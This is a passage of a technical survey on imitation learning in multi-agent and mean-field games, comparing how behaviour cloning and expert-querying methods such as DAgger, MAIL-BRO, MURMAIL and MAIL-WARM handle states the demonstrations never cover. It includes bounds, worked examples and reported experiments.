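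In a game between two drivers, one driver's deviation is dangerous because it puts the other in an unfamiliar state. A mean-field game has infinitely many identical agents, so one agent's deviation has no effect on the others. Each agent chooses its actions based on its own state, but its reward may also depend on how the population is spread across the states, as with drivers in a congested city.

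If every agent uses a policy that exactly matches the expert's on the path, the population has the same distribution over states as the expert population. A single agent that deviates then earns the same reward as it would by deviating among experts. If the experts were in equilibrium, the agent gains nothing by deviating, even if it passes through states that no demonstration contains, so missing coverage is harmless when the match is exact.

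Errors in the copy still matter, and Ramponi, Kolev and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, give bounds on their effect. Let ε be the copying error on the expert's states at the worst step, r_max the largest reward among experts, and L_r a measure of how strongly the spread of the population affects rewards. If the population affects only rewards, the Nash gap of behaviour cloning is at most

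H²(r_max + 2L_r)ε.

This grows with the square of the horizon, like the classic bound for one agent. If the population also affects transitions, with strength L_P, the bound becomes

( H² r_max + 2(1+L_P)^H · (L_r + r_max)/L_P² ) ε.

With 100 steps, r_max = L_r = 1 and ε = 0.001, the first bound is 30. With L_P = 0.1, the second is about 5,500. No agent could gain that much in 100 steps, so the second bound guarantees nothing.

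The exponential factor arises because each agent's mistake makes the environment worse for the rest. Ramponi and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has a safe state and a trap with a reward of −1 per step. Even an agent that plays the safe action falls into the trap with a probability proportional to the share of the population already there. The expert always plays the safe action, so nobody falls in. Suppose that probability is half the share, and agents imitating the expert play the wrong action once in 1,000 steps. About 11% of the population is in the trap after 10 steps and 96% after 20. If the population had no effect on transitions, the share after 20 steps would be 2%.

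The paper plots the resulting loss as the Nash gap, but by the paper's definition it is the value gap. A single agent that never made a mistake would face the same pull from the crowd and fall in almost as often, so it would gain little by deviating. The example therefore shows that a population's losses can compound, but not that the incentive to deviate does. Ramponi and colleagues note that no lower bound is known, so the Nash gap may not have to grow exponentially.

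They also propose a remedy for learners that can practise in the environment. During training, the whole population follows the learner's current policy, and the learner tries to make the resulting state-action frequencies match the expert's. If the largest matching error at any step is ε, the Nash gap is at most ((2L_r + r_max)H + 3L_P r_max H²)ε. With the numbers above, this bound is 3.3, but ε now measures a different error, which may be harder to reduce.

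The mean-field assumption suits city traffic better than it suits two cars at a narrow bridge. It also fails if a route app reacts to individual drivers, because one driver's deviation can then change the routes the app recommends to the others.

### Rational experts

A learner may know that the expert acts in its own interest. How much the learner can infer from this about s1 depends on what rationality requires in states the expert never reaches.

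In game A of the two-route example, where turning leads to a loss against the expert, player 1 loses 1 on each step in s1 if player 2 chooses a and gains 3 if player 2 chooses b. If player 2 chooses a with probability q, player 1's average payoff per step there is 3 − 4q. A Nash equilibrium requires only that this average isn't positive, so q can be anything from 0.75 to 1. Player 2 has no reason to prefer one of these values, because play never reaches s1.

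Subgame perfection is a stricter condition that requires the policies to form an equilibrium from every state onwards, including states the players never reach. In s1, player 2 would rather gain 1 than lose 3, so q must be 1.

The stricter condition doesn't help a learner that doesn't know the payments. It requires player 2 to choose b in game B, but the demonstrations are the same in both games, so the learner can't tell which game it is in. Even a learner that knows the payments may be left with several possibilities. If s1 led to the two drivers' choice between bridge and tunnel, an expert could plan for either driver to take the bridge while the other takes the tunnel, or for both to toss coins, and all three plans would be subgame perfect.

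#### Experts with mistaken beliefs

Experts may have the same gap in their knowledge as the learner. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) studies players who choose best responses to their beliefs about each other. The beliefs are correct on the path of play but can be wrong elsewhere. Since the players see only what happens on the path, they never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs, however often they play.

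In game A, player 1 might avoid s1 because it believes that player 2 would choose a there, when player 2 would in fact choose b. Player 2 expects player 1 never to turn, so it has no reason to change its plan. Both could play this way for years, and their records would match those of a Nash equilibrium, even though with H = 11 player 1 could gain 30 by turning once. Most guarantees for imitation in games assume that the experts are in a Nash equilibrium, but a long history of stable behaviour is only weak evidence that they are.

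Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine develop a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium, in which players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to form beliefs about off-path play. If player 1 knew that choosing b would lower player 2's payoff by 3 per step, player 1 would expect player 2 to choose a. An imitation learner that assumes the expert is rational reasons similarly and must also know the payoffs.

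#### Inferring the rewards first

Inverse reinforcement learning might seem to supply the missing payoffs, but equilibrium behaviour says little about them. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a stag hunt, a one-shot game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together. If the learner observes that both hunt stag, it can conclude only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The payoffs could be either of these:

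| Player 1's choice | Player 2's choice | Player 1's payoff in the original game | Another payoff that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 3 | 2 |
| Hare | Stag | 0 | 0 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 0 |
| Hare | Hare | 1 | −1 |

If player 2 hunts hare, player 1 should hunt hare too under the original payoffs, but should keep hunting stag under the other payoffs. Inferring rewards therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity about the expert's actions, because the expert's payoffs are ambiguous too.

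Freihaut and Ramponi show that more can be learned about the payoffs when experts randomize. They use entropy-regularized games, in which players choose every action sometimes and better actions more often. In their example, one hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. The learner knows that the game is symmetric and how strongly each hunter tends to randomize. It can then calculate that the payoff for stag is about 3 higher than for hare if the other hunter chooses stag, and about 1 lower if the other chooses hare. This rules out the misleading payoffs in the table. The calculation works because the hunters randomize to different degrees, which gives two equations for the two unknown payoff differences.

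A player's action frequencies depend on the average reward of each action, given how the other player behaves, and not on the reward for each combination of actions, so there are generally more unknown rewards than equations. Freihaut and Ramponi recover the rewards up to a constant in zero-sum games where each reward is the sum of two parts, one for each player's action. This assumption excludes games like the river crossing, where the value of a route depends on who else takes it.

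Their guarantees also don't address missing coverage, because they assume the learner can sample uniformly from all states and joint actions, including those the expert would never reach. For experts who randomize, the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest probability either player gives to any action. If Δ is 0.01, this factor is 100 million.

### Several experts

A state that one expert never visits may be on another expert's path. If one expert in ten always drives through s1, a pooled dataset contains plenty of records from s1. In their May 2025 paper, Freihaut and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several Nash equilibria of the same game. The concentrability coefficient would then compare deviations with the average of the experts' visits, so it would be finite if every relevant state appeared in at least one equilibrium. They think such data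 is rarely available.

Pooling can also cause harm if the experts disagree. Suppose that in one pair of drivers, the first always takes the bridge and the second the tunnel, while another pair does the reverse. Each pair needs 10 minutes. A learner that copies each driver separately from the pooled data picks each driver's route by a separate coin toss, so both take the same route half the time and they need 15 minutes on average.

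The same can happen with a single agent if the experts have different goals. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano et al., 2026) studies experts that trade off several objectives, such as speed and safety. Each expert is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The paper proves that behaviour cloning on the pooled data can produce a policy that another policy beats on every objective by at least 1/(3(1−γ)), a third of the highest possible return, and that more data doesn't help.

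For example, suppose a guard starts in room A or room B with equal probability and has two steps. At each step the guard either watches the current room or walks to the other. One expert cares only about room A and the other only about room B, so each goes to its preferred room and stays there. In the pooled records, at the first step, one expert stays and the other leaves in each room, so the learner stays or leaves with equal probability. At the second step both experts stay, so the learner does too. On average the learner watches each room for 0.75 steps, while a guard who always stayed in the starting room would watch each for 1.

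#### Pooling only where experts agree

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm, MA-BC, learns a separate policy for each expert. It pools the records from states where it has seen no disagreement, and elsewhere uses only the expert's own records. For deterministic experts, they prove that the policy for expert ℓ is within

C_ℓ · S_same/(e(1−γ)²N) + S_diff/(e(1−γ)²N_ℓ)

of being Pareto-optimal. S_same and S_diff are the numbers of states where the experts do and don't all agree, N_ℓ is the number of records from expert ℓ, N is the total for all experts, and e is about 2.718. The coefficient C_ℓ is the largest ratio, over the states where all agree, between how often expert ℓ visits a state and how often the pooled data do.

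Suppose ten experts each provide 100,000 records, γ = 0.9, and the experts agree in 950 of 1,000 states. If they also visit those 950 states equally often, C_ℓ is 1 and the bound is 0.05. Learning from one expert's records alone gives a bound of 0.37. But if expert ℓ is the only one to visit even one of the 950 states, C_ℓ rises to 10 and the bound returns to 0.37. A matching lower bound shows that no offline method that learns a policy for each expert can avoid this dependence on overlap in the worst case.

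In three simulated tasks, cloning the pooled data never reached the set of Pareto-optimal policies, however much data there was. Cloning each expert separately reached it, and MA-BC needed fewer records to do so. When Sheebaelhamd and colleagues made the starting states in two of the tasks more random so that the experts' paths overlapped more, MA-BC's advantage grew.

A version for continuous states, tested on a simulated drone, has no guarantee. It uses a record from another expert if the state is close to a recorded one and the action is similar enough. Accepting more distant states helped when there were few records, but as the data grew, the errors this introduced outweighed the benefit.

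The theory behind MA-BC covers a single agent, which loses nothing from wrong policy entries for states its own expert never visits. In a game, those entries can matter. Suppose the learner is copying expert L, which never enters s1, and a second expert regularly drives there and turns right. The pooled data would cover s1 with only the second expert's choice, so MA-BC would find no disagreement there and would add the right turn to its policy for L.

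## Querying the expert in states the demonstrations miss

In the zero-sum two-route example, asking the expert one question can remove regret that no number of demonstrations can. In s1, the expert would have player 2 choose a in game A and b in game B, so the learner can find out which choice is safe by asking what player 2 should do there. With H = 11, this reduces the learner's average regret over the two games from 5 to zero. The learner still doesn't know the payments, but it doesn't need to because its policy now matches that of an expert with zero regret.

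If the expert randomizes, one answer isn't enough. In the betting game, the learner needed about 2,500 of the expert's choices in s1, and therefore about 2.5 million demonstrations. A learner that can go to s1 and ask needs only the 2,500 answers. In their October 2025 paper, Freihaut and colleagues show that querying can't remove the 1/ε² factor. Even in a single-state game of Matching Pennies with slightly altered payoffs, reaching a Nash gap of ε requires on the order of 1/ε² answers.

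It is hard to reach the states where a query would help. The usual models let a learner query the expert only in states it visits, and the players reach s1 only if at least one of them deviates from the expert's policy. Which deviations matter depends on payoffs the learner can't see and on mistakes it doesn't know it is making. Choosing roads at random works in the two-route example, but if reaching s1 required ten correct choices in a row between two roads, a random driver would get there about once in 1,024 episodes.

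### DAgger

The standard way to combine practice with questions comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a policy to the records.
2. The learner runs its policy and notes the states it reaches.
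3. The expert gives the action it would take in each of these states.
4. The learner adds the answers to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the learner keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

In early rounds, the expert can also control some of the steps so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better policy would never enter.

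The learner keeps its old data because each new policy visits slightly different states. Ross and colleagues analyse DAgger as online learning, in which an algorithm chooses a policy in each round and then receives a loss. A "no-regret" algorithm has an average loss that approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Refitting to all the data is no-regret for a common class of loss functions. So if some policy in the learner's class matches the expert with error ε on the collected states, at least one of the policies DAgger produces has an error of about ε in the states it visits itself.

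The value gap of that policy is at most about μHε, plus a remainder that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. μ is the recoverability parameter from the single-agent bounds. For H = 50, μ = 2 and ε = 0.001, the main term is 0.1, while the classic bound of εH² for behaviour cloning gives 2.5. The advantage disappears in the trap environment, where μ is as large as H and querying the expert doesn't improve the worst case.

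Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert. The learner was a linear rule that set the steering five times a second from a small image of the track. When trained by behaviour cloning, it kept falling off the track however many laps the human drove, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each with about one lap of data, it never fell off.

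In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle, where it had no examples to follow. Training on more of the expert's games didn't help. DAgger collected the expert's actions for those positions, and the policy trained on them learned to get free, covering about 3,000 units of distance on stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300.

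DAgger does not solve the problem of strategic deviations, because the learner queries the expert only in states its own policy reaches. In the two-route game, a copy that sends player 1 to s2 never enters s1, so it never queries the expert there.

### Trying every deviation

BLADES, an algorithm by Tang and colleagues, extends DAgger to games by adding deviations to its rollouts. It starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations. In each round, for each agent and each possible deviation, it runs the current policy with that agent deviating and queries the expert in the states that follow. The loss for the round is the learner's average error along the path of the worst deviation. BLADES then updates the policy with a no-regret algorithm. After the last round, it returns the policy that did best on validation data.

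If the final loss of BLADES is at most ε, its regret gap is at most of order εuH, where u is the recoverability parameter adapted to games. MALICE has the same guarantee but, unlike BLADES, needs an expert that visits every state.

It needs a lot of computation because, like MALICE, it runs through every deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work and give no bound on the number of questions. Most of the runs are redundant. In the earlier example with 10 states, the 200 trillion deviations can lead to at most 10 different states. A method that looked for states to ask about, instead of going through the deviations, would need less computation.

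### Letting an opponent find the mistakes

In their May 2025 paper, Freihaut and colleagues focus on the deviation that would most exploit the current copy. Their algorithm, MAIL-BRO, uses a best-response oracle, which takes one player's policy and returns a best response for the other. In each round, the learner obtains a best response to each player's copy, samples a state from the resulting play, and asks the expert for one action there. It then raises the probability of that action in that state. At the end, it returns the policies from a randomly chosen round.

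Game A, the version of the two-route game in which player 1 loses by turning against the expert, shows how this directs the questions. Player 1 gains an average of 3 − 4q per step in s1 if player 2's copy chooses a with probability q. If q starts at 0.5, player 1 gains by turning, so the oracle sends player 1 to s1, where the expert's answers raise q. Once q passes 0.75, player 1 would lose by turning. The oracle then keeps player 1 on the road to s2, and the questions about s1 stop although q is still below 1.

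MAIL-BRO needs on the order of

S·A²/((1−γ)⁴ε⁴)

questions, up to logarithmic factors, for an expected Nash gap of ε. The fourth power arises in two stages. The proof bounds the Nash gap by the square root of the average squared copying error, and after K rounds that average is of order 1/√K. The gap therefore shrinks only as K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many questions.

An imitation learner can't normally build the oracle itself, because finding a best response requires knowing the rewards. Someone else would have to supply it, such as a tester who knows the rewards and tries to exploit each new version of the learner.

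MURMAIL, from the same paper, replaces the oracle with an opponent that looks for disagreement between the copy and the expert. The opponent receives an artificial reward in each state equal to the squared distance between their action probabilities:

‖π_E(· | s) − π̂(· | s)‖².

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the opponent to maximise this reward. The learner then asks the expert about a state from the resulting play and updates its copy, as in MAIL-BRO. A best response cannot reach more disagreement than the worst-case opponent, so reducing the worst-case disagreement also protects against best responses.

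The learner doesn't know the expert's probabilities, but it can estimate the reward from two independent answers, A and A′, to the same question:

1{A = A′} − 2π̂(A | s) + Σ π̂(a | s)²,

where 1{A = A′} is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. If the expert always chooses a and the copy tosses a fair coin, the estimate is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is the true squared distance. If both toss fair coins, the estimate is 0.5 when the answers agree and −0.5 when they differ, so it averages zero. With only one answer, the learner couldn't tell the expert's randomness from its own error.

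These extra questions are expensive. The opponent needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes of training in each of 1/ε⁴ rounds, and the total comes to

S⁴·A⁵/((1−γ)¹²ε⁸).

MURMAIL also queries the expert in states where the learned policy is wrong but no opponent could exploit the error. Freihaut and colleagues suggest starting from a policy cloned from existing demonstrations, so that the opponent concentrates on states the demonstrations don't cover.

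### Exploring first and copying afterwards

MAIL-WARM, from the October 2025 paper, first learns how to reach every state that either player could reach by deviating, then collects the expert's choices in those states. It doesn't search for the current learned policy's mistakes.

To prepare player 2's copy, MAIL-WARM lets the expert play for player 2 while player 1 explores. For each state and step, it uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to maximize an artificial reward, which is 1 if player 1 is in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It saves every policy the algorithm produces for player 1. MAIL-WARM then runs many new episodes, each with a randomly chosen saved policy for player 1, and clones player 2's recorded choices. It swaps the roles to produce player 1's copy.

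After this exploration, the new data cover every state that a deviation can reach with probability at least some small δ. Freihaut and colleagues prove that a deviation reaches any such state and takes a given action there at most 2SAH times as often as that state and action occur together in the new data. In the two-route example with H = 11, this limit is 132, whereas C_max was infinite for an expert that never turned. States that deviations reach with probability below δ add little to the Nash gap, because the players are rarely there.

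Cloning on the new data gives a Nash gap of order ε with

H⁷·S³·A³/ε²

questions, up to logarithmic factors. The single-state game proves that no method can improve on the exponent of ε.

This published count leaves out the expert's moves during exploration, when it plays as the opponent. Counting those moves adds a term of order S⁴A²H⁸/ε. It doesn't change the exponent, because 1/ε² outgrows 1/ε as ε shrinks, but it can be the larger term in practice. For 72 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, it is 18 times as large as the published term, ignoring constants and logarithms.

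#### Features in place of states

A method that has to reach every state separately can't handle a game with trillions of positions. In their paper on linear Markov games, Viano and colleagues explore features instead. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, again lets one player explore while the expert plays for the other. The exploring player receives a bonus of

√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

for a state and action with feature vector φ, where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the data so far plus the identity matrix. The bonus is large for combinations of features that the data don't yet cover. If a state and action have a feature of their own with value 1, their bonus is 1 before the first visit and 0.1 after 99 visits. The learner plans its route to collect these bonuses, records the expert's answers along the way, and clones them when it has enough.

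The number of questions is of order H⁷d⁴B⁴/ε², where d is the number of features and B bounds the size of the weights in the game. It doesn't depend on the number of states, but the features still have to describe the game and the expert's policy well enough, as in cloning from demonstrations.

For small games this bound can be worse than MAIL-WARM's. For the race on the 3 × 3 board, with 72 states and 4 actions, S³A³ is about 24 million. With a separate feature for each state and action, d is 288 and d⁴ is about 7 billion. Even with the 80 features based on relative positions, d⁴ is 41 million. The bound is better than MAIL-WARM's when a few features describe a very large number of states.

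### Comparing the number of questions

The methods differ most visibly in how their bounds depend on ε:

| Method | What it needs besides an expert that answers | Factor in the bound | Factor at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADES | Runs with every deviation | No bound on questions | – |
| MAIL-BRO | A best-response oracle | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 |
| MURMAIL | Practice in the game | 1/ε⁸ | 100,000,000 |
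| MAIL-WARM | Practice in the game | 1/ε² | 100 |
| LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC | Practice and suitable features | 1/ε² | 100 |

These factors alone don't determine which method needs the fewest questions. For 3 states, 2 actions, a horizon of 11 and ε = 0.1, the full bounds come to about 1.8 billion questions for MAIL-BRO, 420 billion for MAIL-WARM and 8 × 10²³ for MURMAIL, leaving out constants, logarithms and MAIL-WARM's exploration phase. MAIL-WARM's bound is smaller than MAIL-BRO's only when ε is below about 0.006.

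These figures are bounds rather than forecasts. The two-route example has exactly this size, yet one query in s1 solves it if the expert is deterministic. The bounds have to cover much harder games, and their proofs are loose in the horizon and the number of states.

### Experiments in games

Freihaut and colleagues tested MURMAIL on a small version of the game from their lower bound, in which either player can move both players off the expert's path. This version had seven states and three actions per player, and they averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The game has several equilibria, some of which pass through state s1. They could control the concentrability coefficient without changing the game by mixing these equilibria in different proportions.

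When the expert never entered s1, the coefficient was infinite and behaviour cloning failed, but MURMAIL still reduced the Nash gap by querying the expert. When the expert visited s1 often, cloning needed less data than MURMAIL. Cloning also learned faster in a randomly generated ten-state game where episodes started in every state equally often. Querying was therefore a poor use of the expert's time when coverage was good.

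On the 3 × 3 board, where cloning had a persistent Nash gap, both MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM reduced the gap as they queried the expert more. Their results didn't depend on how many states the expert's own play covered. MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

Viano and colleagues tested LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC on the same board. It reduced the gap with both the 288 separate features and the 80 relational ones, and did so faster with the smaller set. Cloning from demonstrations had failed with both sets, so its failure was due to the states in the data and not to the features alone.

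#### Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4

For larger games, Viano and colleagues developed DQN-Explore-BC, which learns the features with a neural network as it explores. The network predicts how much exploration bonus each action will lead to, and its internal representation of the position supplies the features for the next round of bonuses. A separate network then clones the expert's answers.

In Tic-Tac-Toe, the expert was a program that computes perfect play. Cloning its games left a large Nash gap, while DQN-Explore-BC minimized it. The game has only 765 distinct legal positions, counting rotations and reflections as the same.

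Connect4 has more than 4 trillion positions, too many to compute a best response to the learned policy, so Viano and colleagues measured how often the policy won as first player against several opponents. The expert was again a perfect solver. The first player can force a win in Connect4, so an exact copy of the solver would win every game.

Five of the opponents chose their moves at random but favoured those the solver rated highly, with more randomness at higher noise levels. The sixth was an approximate best response. While in a losing position, it made random moves that didn't lose at once, to push the learner into unfamiliar positions. Once a mistake by the learner gave it a winning position, it switched to perfect play.

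| Opponent | Win rate of DQN-Explore-BC | Win rate of cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

The clone did worst against the strongest opponents and won only about half its games against one that played almost at random. Querying the expert helped a lot against opponents of every strength, but the resulting policy was still far from safe. It failed to win in 79% of its games against the approximate best response, and a true best response could do at least as well against it. The results are averages over three random seeds.

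#### Whether exploration needs to be clever

Viano and colleagues also replaced the exploration bonus with uniformly random actions. On a 5 × 5 board, this worked slightly better than DQN-Explore-BC. Episodes were short, and random moves soon reached every position that mattered.

The simple rule did badly in a game where the dangerous state lay at the end of a particular sequence of eight actions, with two choices at each step. By the paper's calculation, random play needs 128 attempts on average to reach that state once. DQN-Explore-BC found the sequence and eliminated the Nash gap. Random exploration may therefore be good enough when an opponent can exploit the learner within a few moves.

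### Asking only when plausible experts disagree

The methods so far query the expert only during training. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda describe a learner that can always query the expert, but does so less and less often. It doesn't need to seek out s1 in advance, because it queries the expert if an accident or another agent takes it there.

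The learner starts with a list of possible experts and a prior probability for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule whenever the expert acts. At each step it ranks the candidates by probability and considers only those that have at least α times the combined probability of themselves and every candidate ranked above them. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it. These minimum probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner lets the expert act.

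In s2, experts L and R both turn right, so the minimum probability of a right turn is 1 and the learner never asks. In s1, L never turns right and R never turns left, so both minimums are zero and the learner always asks. Disagreement can also be partial. If one candidate turns right with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.5, the learner turns right with probability 0.5, turns left with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2.

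As long as the true expert is among the candidates the learner takes seriously, this rule ensures that the learner never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the expert would. In particular, it never does anything the expert would never do in the same situation. The true expert remains among these candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true expert's prior probability. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, this bound is 99%.

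Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also limit the number of questions. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, then

E[ Σ θ_t³ ] ≤ A·(24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of actions. The sum runs over an unlimited number of steps, so the probability of asking has to fall towards zero, although the learner may never stop asking completely. The bound itself is enormous. With two actions and the values above, it is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

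In the paper's example, the assistant asks far fewer questions. It learns to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency by copying an employee who chooses four features of each restaurant at random, with different probabilities for each client. There are 531,441 possible employees. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 involved a request, the assistant asked the employee about 487 times on average. No client found the recommendations suspicious enough to leave in any of the 20 runs.

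Another theorem concerns disasters. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the expert always in control, it is also unlikely with the learner in control, again provided that the true expert remains among the serious candidates. The environment must also respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. With the values above, however, the bound is too weak to be useful even for a single step unless the event's probability under the expert is below about 10^(−73,000). The simpler guarantee about individual actions is more informative here.

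Both guarantees require the true expert to be among the candidates, an assumption Cohen, Hutter and Nanda regard as unrealistic in many settings. If every candidate turns right in s1 but the real expert would turn left, the learner turns right without asking. α is also hard to choose, because it should be well below w, which the designer doesn't know.

### Limits of asking

There may be no expert available to answer questions. A company may have years of driving records but no access to the drivers. Freihaut and colleagues accept that interactive methods apply to fewer real situations than methods that use fixed data. This is less of a limitation when the expert is a program. If developers want a new route app to imitate its predecessor, they can give the old version any traffic state and record its recommendations. The experts in the multi-agent experiments were also all programs, so the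 number of questions mattered less than it would with people.

When the expert is human, the timing of the questions matters as well as their number. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* mentions a method that keeps asking for a while once it starts, because people find a few long interruptions more convenient than many short ones. This method asks more questions in total but requires fewer periods of supervision.

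Reaching the states may also be dangerous. MAIL-WARM deliberately goes wherever a deviation could lead, so it could drive a car into a ditch. In Super Tux Kart, the game put the kart back on the track after each fall. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda contrast such settings with a driver that has only one car and a sales representative who can't restart a relationship with a client. An accurate simulator avoids the danger, but they point out that many environments, including the behaviour of real clients, are too hard to simulate. A learner that asks only when it is uncertain avoids deliberate exploration, but it needs an expert on call who can answer in time, which is hard if the car is skidding in s1.

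The learner might instead describe a dangerous state and ask about it without going there. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda mention earlier experiments in which a learner could ask about any state on a finite list. In the two-route example, the learner could find out the expert's choice in s1 without anyone taking that road. In a larger game, the learner would still have to work out which states to describe.

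People may also answer badly about situations they never face, and the experiments above provide little evidence on whether they do. A solver's answers are equally good in every position, so the Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4 results are not evidence of how well people judge unfamiliar positions. The Super Tux Kart experiment used a human, whose answers in the learner's states were good enough to keep the kart on the track. But the right response near the edge of a track is fairly obvious, and an experienced player has probably been there before.

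How much bad answers matter depends on the kind of error. If an expert gives the wrong one of two answers 20% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is wrong only about 6% of the time. Asking again doesn't help if the expert has a mistaken belief about the situation. For example, a driver who has never skidded may say "brake hard" every time they are asked what to do in a skid.

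In games, the experts' lack of experience can partly explain why s1 is off-path. In a self-confirming equilibrium, player 1 may avoid s1 only because it is wrong about what player 2 would do there. Querying the expert at s1 would then reveal player 2's bad choice, and the learner would copy it. The regret gap would be zero, but player 1 could exploit the learner as easily as it could exploit the expert. The bounds for MAIL-BRO, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM exclude this case by assuming the expert plays a Nash equilibrium.
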